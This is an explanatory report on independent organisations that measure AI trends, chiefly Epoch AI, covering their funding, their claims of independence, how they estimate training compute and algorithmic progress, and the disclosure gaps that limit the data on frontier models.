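# Independent organisations that measure AI trends: their funding, their framing choices and the AI priorities that rest on their data

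## Who measures AI trends, and who uses the figures

Trend-measurement organisations collect and publish data on how artificial intelligence is changing. Most are small nonprofits. Governments, journalists, investors and grantmakers use their figures on how fast the computing power behind new models is growing, how well models score on tests, and when researchers expect AI to match human abilities. Some of these users rely on the figures to set AI priorities, which are decisions about which AI risks, research questions or interventions get money, staff and attention first.

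People who fund or work on AI risk disagree about one such decision. A funder can back a specific intervention that is nearly ready and will produce results within a year or two, or back broad risk assessment, which takes longer and tries to work out which dangers are largest and which remedies would address them. The choice depends partly on AI timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be before AI has transformative effects on the world. A five-year assessment would come too late if those effects are three years away, but if they are fifteen years away, conditions may have changed too much by then for the quick intervention to be useful.

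In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord defends work that takes years to produce results. He roughly defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5. A project that needs five years therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline, so it is still the better choice if it was originally several times better than the alternative. Ord reads the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term and a 35% chance in the next, which would leave a project that matures in January 2033 with only 37% of its value. Ord also grants that work on AI risk is more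 neglected now than it will be later, which favours projects that can produce results immediately. He still guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.

A commenter replying to *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepted the wide spread of dates but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough note, argues that the answer depends on what a person has to offer. It suggests that researchers who can start immediately would plausibly do the most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by preparing for AI that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. It argues that funders do better to prepare for 2035, because few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. *Short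 Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished research agenda keeps its value even if AI comes soon, since people could hand it to AI systems to continue.

Funders and forecasters use trend figures to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Luke Muehlhauser manages AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and the largest listed donor to the nonprofit Epoch AI. In a testimonial for Epoch's 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026), he called AI timelines "a key crux" of the AI grantmaking strategy and said that Epoch's reports had been a frequent source of parameter values for an updated timelines analysis. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that he and his colleagues took the recent rate of software progress directly from one of Epoch's indices and entered it into their model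 of when advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves. These statements, which Epoch gathered in a survey of its own audience, are good evidence that funders and forecasters use the figures but only weak evidence of how much any figure has influenced a grant.

### Compute, algorithms, benchmarks and trend lines

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

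Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model needed 10^24 operations to reach some score, and two years later a better-designed model reached the same score with a quarter as many. The compute requirement would have halved each year. A developer who adopted the better design and held compute constant would have gained about as much as one who kept the old design and quadrupled the compute.

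The "fixed level of performance" usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI models. Once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer separate them. Partly for that reason, Epoch introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. The ECI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into a single score for each model. Lifland's group used this index.

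A trend line is a line that an analyst fits through dated measurements. Many AI quantities grow exponentially, so analysts often give the slope as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at the fitted rate. A quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a period t. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of task that AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. That is just over ten doublings, which makes the tasks roughly 1,250 times longer. METR has since measured faster growth. At a doubling time of four months, six years would contain 18 doublings, or growth of about 260,000 times. Forecasts are therefore very sensitive to the estimated doubling time, and they also assume that the trend will continue.

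### The organisations

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation in April 2022 after the success of a paper on training compute. It keeps databases of AI models, chips, computing clusters and data centres, builds and runs benchmarks, and publishes forecasts. It has changed how it describes itself. In its founding announcement, it said its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would come, to guide grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers. Its *2022 impact report* likewise described a research group that forecasts transformative AI. On its press page, Epoch AI now calls itself a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit" and presents forecasting as one of several activities.

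AI Impacts, whose site now calls it a research project led by Katja Grace, measures expert opinion. Since 2016 it has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be and how good or bad the consequences may be. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 round. Ord used the 2022 and 2023 answers, together with Epoch's summary of published timelines, to argue that nobody should forecast only a narrow range of dates.

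METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with some autonomy. It says it aims to understand whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its donor appeal, *Why donate?*, METR describes its research as central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts.

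The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions. *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* (Tegan, 2022) introduced it in December 2022 as an attempt to make the science of forecasting useful for decisions. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, known for studying how accurate experts' predictions are. The institute convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *About FRI*). It also runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts.

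Stanford University's *AI Index* mainly compiles data collected by others. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes it each year. Its stated mission is to provide "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the public. The 2026 edition, the ninth, takes its data on notable AI models from Epoch.

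### What the companies keep to themselves

Independent measurement of AI trends matters mainly because the companies that build AI do not publish everything they know. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave this gap as the reason for the organisation's data work in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and researchers outside the companies have "only a limited and delayed view".

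Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, of the 102 notable models in Epoch's dataset for 2025, developers released 81 without their training code and 4 with open-source training code. Companies alone produced 93 of the models and universities alone produced 2, so academic papers can supply little of the missing information. For several of their most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size of the training dataset or the length of training.

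Missing data of this kind also distorts trends. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, so anyone who plotted only the disclosed numbers could conclude that models had stopped growing. Stanford HAI warns that the flat line probably understates the real growth. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate without a company's help, kept rising over the same period. To judge whether models are still growing, readers have to trust the people who make those estimates.

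### Three meanings of "independent"

Epoch, METR and the AI Index all claim independence, which can mean three different things: that donors cannot influence what an organisation publishes, that the companies whose products it measures cannot influence it, and that the organisation does not start from a view about how dangerous AI is.

Epoch and METR both rely mainly on donations, so their independence from donors has to be editorial, meaning that they can choose what to publish and say without a funder's or client's approval. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" among the questions Epoch asks before it takes on a partner. The word "publishable" matters because some of Epoch's work for clients, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics, stays private.

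These organisations differ in how closely they are tied to AI companies. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but AI companies give it access to models and significant free usage. Epoch sells research and evaluations to several companies whose models it tracks, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The AI Index's steering committee is mostly academics but includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google.

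METR openly holds that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that the world needs early warning. AI Impacts' home page lists, below its surveys, a blog post titled "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". Epoch has no such official view. Epoch also takes money from companies, which METR does not, so a reader who asks only whether the two are "independent" will miss differences in both their funding and their stated views.

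Sevilla says Epoch aims to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, on the theory that better-informed people make better decisions on average. He does not expect to agree with every decision that the work informs. He says Epoch makes no official policy recommendations but will explain a policy's consequences. If a government proposed to regulate every model above some level of training compute, Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and point out that the threshold must rise over time to keep that number small. He also says that the staff are split over whether AI progress will benefit society, and that the organisation is "decidedly neutral" on AI progress. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided that their main purpose is public understanding.

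Sevilla does not claim that Epoch is neutral in choosing its subjects. He says it has "an opinionated view on what questions are most important to work on". Under the founding announcement, a reader asked how Epoch weighed the danger that its analyses would excite people about building larger models. A team member recalled at least three instances in which they had decided against a project or edited information out of an article, for reasons such as not wanting to call attention to a topic. The same person argued that people in AI safety had grown too reluctant to discuss such things openly. Three early cases are limited evidence, and Sevilla has since committed Epoch to sharing what the data shows without tailoring it to a narrative. Still, omissions like these can affect which numbers the public sees, even if every published number is accurate.

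Epoch seems to have a reputation for even-handedness, at least in some circles. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reported that all camps in Washington's federal policy debates trust it highly. Her remark is one of the testimonials Epoch chose to print, so it is weak evidence of whether others disagree.

### Data as shared infrastructure

Data on AI trends has become shared infrastructure. A few producers supply it to many users, and duplicating it would be expensive. Farmers, airlines and insurers rely on a weather service in a similar way, and none of them would build a second network of stations to check its observations.

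Users of Epoch's work include the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency, and *AI 2027* also draws on it. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center used Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's, and his report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the company developed a method with Epoch for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, and that it applies this method to its own internal models.

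Few organisations measure AI trends. When Sevilla looked for organisations to compare with Epoch, he could name only partial analogues: the AI Index, the data publisher Our World in Data and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The organisations also draw on a small pool of people. For example, Epoch listed Ajeya Cotra as a board member in January 2026, and she is also on METR's technical staff.

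Epoch had 21 full-time staff and spent $5 million in 2025. Its work includes selecting notable models by hand and tracking data centre construction through satellite images and permits. METR competes with the leading AI companies for talent, as Barnes explained on its behalf in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Some of the data could not be reproduced on any budget, such as the answers AI researchers gave in 2016 about what they expected.

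Sharing an existing dataset with one more reader costs its maker almost nothing, so there is good reason to share it but little incentive to build a second one. Most people who doubt a figure therefore cannot commission a competing one and have to examine how the measurers arrived at it.

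## Estimates of training compute from public documents

Readers can redo much of the calculation behind Epoch AI's training compute figures because Epoch publishes its working. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One estimates the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the other from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a developer has published a total, Epoch enters that in the database.

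### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch prefers to count operations when it knows enough about the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for most such models the calculation reduces to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

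Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta disclosed the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for training compute. Meta may have used the same formula, in which case the match confirms the inputs but not the method.

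The formula is less accurate for some models. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so Epoch counts only those. The formula can also be inaccurate for small models. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow, Epoch added up the operations layer by layer and got about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives about 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% more, mainly because almost a third of the parameters sit in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up a table takes no multiplication. In Llama 3.1 405B, such tables hold at most about 1% of the parameters, so they have little effect on the estimate.

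The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch takes 30–50% as typical for large runs. Llama 3.1 405B is again the example here, with illustrative hardware figures. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so 16,000 of them running for 69 days at 40% utilisation would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Someone who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation could estimate anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 (at 30%) to 4.8 × 10^25 (at 50%).

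In practice, an estimate often requires more than one assumption. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch had to assume the number format, which determines the chip's peak speed, and a utilisation of 30%. It estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

### When a company discloses nothing

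For many of the best-known models, too little information is public to use either method, so Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It collects models whose training compute and scores are both public, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve relating the two. It then uses the curves to convert each of the model's scores into a compute estimate and takes the median. Newer models tend to score higher with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

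To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3 model, and 4.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-v2. This is respectable accuracy for such indirect evidence, but the test could only use models with known compute, and closed models may score differently on benchmarks for the same compute.

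Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each record. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The labels have had these meanings since June 2024, according to Epoch's *Changelog*. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute estimate may be more certain than the label implies. Many people who quote the central estimate leave out the range.

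For Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI started from what xAI had revealed about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It estimated that training took 246 million hours of H100 time, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch puts the total at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague". The hardware formula gives a lower figure, between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the usual utilisation. Lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 performs about twice as fast, could account for the difference.

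### Checks from outside

The best check on these estimates would be for a company to publish the true figure after outsiders had estimated it. For the closed models near the top of Epoch's list, the evidence is much more indirect.

Inflection, a competitor of OpenAI, reported that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. It had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the previous version, and Epoch assumes that the better model used at least as much. On that assumption, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. It isn't clear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, and if it relied on the same leaks or estimates as everyone else, the agreement adds little support for Epoch's estimate.

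Epoch AI's listed estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is probably too low. Its list of the largest models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly two to nine times the listed figure. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the range from the spending analysis. However, Tootoonchian was describing an aim, and he may not have meant raw compute.

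### How the sample changes the growth rate

Errors of this size affect a trend less than an estimate for a single model, provided that they aren't all in the same direction. A twofold error is small compared with the growth of training compute over a decade. The choice of models can affect the trend more than these errors do.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled data on 123 milestone systems, and Epoch's database grew from this collection. The paper found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. It also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every 10 months. Earlier estimates varied widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012–2018 from 15 systems,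 while Alex Lyzhov had found one of more than two years for 2018–2020. The first implies that compute grew nearly 12-fold a year, and the second less than 1.5-fold. Sevilla and his co-authors attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend line to both groups of models. But they acknowledged that they had picked the very large models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.

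In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model. A model now qualified if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The frontier trend was noticeably faster under this definition than under the old one. The table gives the main results, with each growth rate converted into a doubling time.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
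|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
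| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

The AlphaGo systems played the board game Go and spent most of their training compute on simulated games. Epoch left them out as unrepresentative, which is reasonable, but excluding these two models raises the recent frontier growth rate from 3.3× to 4.2× a year. Over three years, that is the difference between 36-fold and 74-fold growth. The 9.5× rate for language models is a poor guide to the future, because these models started small and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. Estimates over short periods are also unreliable. The 4.4× rate for the two years after February 2022 has a 90% interval of 1.5× to 11.8×, which is too wide to show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

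Some choices have little effect on the estimated growth rate. In a later analysis of what drives the growth, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between trends for the top 5, 10 or 15 models, and very similar results for starting years from 2017 to 2019. In 2024, Epoch recommended summarising the growth as 4–5× a year. As of September 2026, it estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

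The definition of a "notable" model is looser. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or a high training cost, and staff can add others that they judge equally notable. (Epoch AI's main data page still lists the older threshold of 1,000 citations.) The cost rule could itself steepen the trend, because the minimum is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. With Grok 4 at $490 million, the minimum is now about $5 million, so models that qualify on cost alone have to be larger than those that qualified a few years ago.

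Estimates also depend on what counts as training. Epoch's figure for a model covers pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and includes the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on. Epoch records compute for finetuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. This division mattered little when developers used about 1% as much compute for post-training, the stages after pretraining, as for pretraining. Since late 2024 they have used much more for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so an analyst who leaves it out will understate the growth in training compute.

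Epoch also leaves out experiments that don't lead directly to a released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch's reading of press reports. Even with the largest cluster, longest run and highest price that Epoch considered, GPT-4.5's final training run would have cost about $1.2 billion. Most of the $5 billion went on work that charts of training compute don't include.

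### GPT-5 and compute as a proxy for capability

OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Continuing that pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 while performing better on many useful tasks.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to reinforcement learning. It roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold with no loss of performance. In an illustrative example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to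 a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

In 2024, Epoch called training compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. This is probably still true when models differ greatly in compute. A model trained with a thousandth of GPT-5's compute, for example, is unlikely to match it soon. But a change of method can cut the compute needed tenfold, which is more than the difference between most competing models in 2025, so compute is a poor way to rank models of the same year.

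The episode also changes what the 5× growth rate means. Epoch defines the frontier by compute, so it includes a huge model with disappointing results but may exclude an excellent smaller one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant about 56 times as much. The 5× rate describes the largest training runs, and applying it to the most capable models requires a further argument.

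In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find "genuine predictive signal" in compute trends because these follow from the economics of hardware. This supports using the trends to forecast how much compute companies will have. It offers less support for converting compute directly into capability, and Sarma and colleagues call for independent tests of the influential models that do so.

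Epoch expected the dip to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. That is plausible, given how many chips OpenAI has bought since. OpenAI has now released several versions of GPT-6, but public documents don't show whether they used more. In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run.

### The missing models of 2025 and 2026

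Epoch's dataset is arguably weakest on the models that matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 systems, taking most of the compute figures from Epoch's data. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems had both the compute estimate and the METR time horizon needed to relate the two measures. Costa is the sole author of this preprint and chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the exact proportions may not hold for closed models in general.

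By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in EU law. Nineteen came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch rated none of its estimates for these nineteen models as high-precision and gave no number for eight of them. Those eight include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, "reasoning" models that use extra compute when they answer. This raises their benchmark scores, so Epoch can't infer training compute from the scores. Reinforcement learning has thus weakened both the link between compute and capability and the fallback method of estimating compute from benchmark scores when companies disclose nothing.

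Epoch discloses several limits of its data in its documentation. It reports that coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, and it aims to add prominent releases within days. It warns that the whole process depends on public information, and it marks Speculative estimates on its charts. But a model can be in the database without a compute estimate, and the interactive charts show only models with something to plot, so a reader looking at a trend line won't see how many recent models are missing from it.

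Costa argues that the gaps are not random, since disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. The resulting bias could go in either direction. If closed developers have secretly completed much larger training runs than Grok 4's, the published trend is too low. If they have mostly followed the approach used for GPT-5, training smaller models for longer with reinforcement learning, a line through the largest known runs is too high. At a growth rate of 5× a year, the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, six times the compute used for Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or outsiders can no longer see the largest runs, and they can't determine which from the database.

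The same problem affects predictions about future models. Epoch AI once extrapolated that there would be around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The count covers only announced models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so a total below 30 could be due to developers' secrecy rather than to fewer models being trained.

Developers could fix most of this with little effort. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what they disclose about pretraining, uses a criterion that requires the compute of the final run to only one significant figure. Even a figure that rough would settle the disagreement over GPT-4.5.

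Epoch has put more effort into measuring whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. Company totals include the experiments and reinforcement learning that per-model figures can miss, and outsiders can check them against chip sales and financial reports. But they don't show how much compute went into any one model, so nobody can use them to work out how much capability a given amount of training produces.

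## Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers often express algorithmic progress through *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows g-fold a year:

effective compute = training compute × g^t

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If g is 3, a training run of 10^25 FLOP with this year's methods produces as capable a model as a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls to a third each year.

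Nobody can observe the rate of algorithmic progress directly, and recent estimates run from about 2× to 60× a year. Over three years, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall about 9-fold at the lowest estimate and more than 200,000-fold at the highest. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

### Separating better methods from bigger models

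Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models of different sizes and dates. They work out how much of the difference in performance comes from size and attribute the rest to the date. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months.

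Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters and more training data. They then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and estimated the rates of increase from the data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7× reduction per year, usually reported as 3×, with a 95% interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×.

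The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts algorithmic progress at "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a 2024 study. That range is now too narrow. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, gives an interval of 1.5× to 64× for the same estimate, recalculated with updated data. He also accepts that a criticism by Parker Whitfill is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and without that assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

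Dates and compute also rise together. Developers adopted better methods while they were building bigger models, so the data can't easily show which of the two improved performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by comparing models that differ only in size. They took each model's capability score C, calculated with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute F:

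C = k × ln(F) + b

Within a family of models built with the same methods and data, b is constant, so the slope gives k. With k fixed, each remaining model has its own b, which measures the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, then g = exp(Δb/k). The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a g of about 6× a year.

Because k divides the exponent, a small error in k has a large effect on the estimate. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama families, with four models each. The first two gave estimates of 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 had a lower k and gave 20×. The full range was 1× to 50×. Ho and his co-authors distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

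The team also tried other methods on largely the same data. Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on which models counted as the frontier. This method probably underestimates algorithmic progress, since it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×. The team's central estimates therefore differed sevenfold, even though they all used the same capability score.

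### Catching up with an old frontier

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) technical governance team examined what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match an existing model's capability with less compute. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how quickly better methods improve the best models for a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on how old methods would have performed with more compute than anyone gave them at the time.

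Scher took compute estimates from Epoch's database and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average using weights Scher chose himself gave 57×, which he rounded to 60× for the title.

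The higher figure depends heavily on one trend line, for models that scored at least 45. The compute needed to reach that score fell about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that line, the weighted average drops to about 25× a year. The first model on the line is xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues had warned of the same problem in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release, which works out to a reduction of more than 200 million-fold a year.

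Errors in compute estimates also distort this estimate more than they distort a trend in training compute. The method selects the model trained with the least compute at each score, so a model whose compute Epoch underestimated can determine the trend line. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, until he corrected the records of a few models.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×. Shah withdrew the claim and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. He still thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks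 and partly because newer reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when the model runs.

Scher and Shah then each predicted how much less compute a model would need a year later to score about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold, so they disagreed less than their argument had suggested. The deadline has now passed, but a fair check requires scores from the version of the index that Scher used and a reliable compute figure for the model that reached that score with the least compute.

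One dataset from MIT can produce nearly the whole range of published estimates, depending on how algorithmic progress is defined. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of this period, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart. That is roughly 3.5× a year. But the smallest amount of compute used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had already passed that score by January 2023. If the reductions took from then until March 2025, they come to roughly 6× and 60× a year.

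Mertens and colleagues also found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Better methods did much more to reduce the compute that small models need than to improve the best models.

### Distillation and better data

Later developers can catch up quickly because they can learn from earlier models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Ho's Epoch AI review, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually count only the small model's, so the compute that went into the large one appears as an efficiency gain.

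The main *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes models thought to be distilled, because Ho and his co-authors wanted to measure how much capability comes from the compute in a final training run. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Each choice suits the question it was meant to answer, but developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Including distilled models made little difference in the *Rosetta Stone* data, changing the estimate from 6× to 5×.

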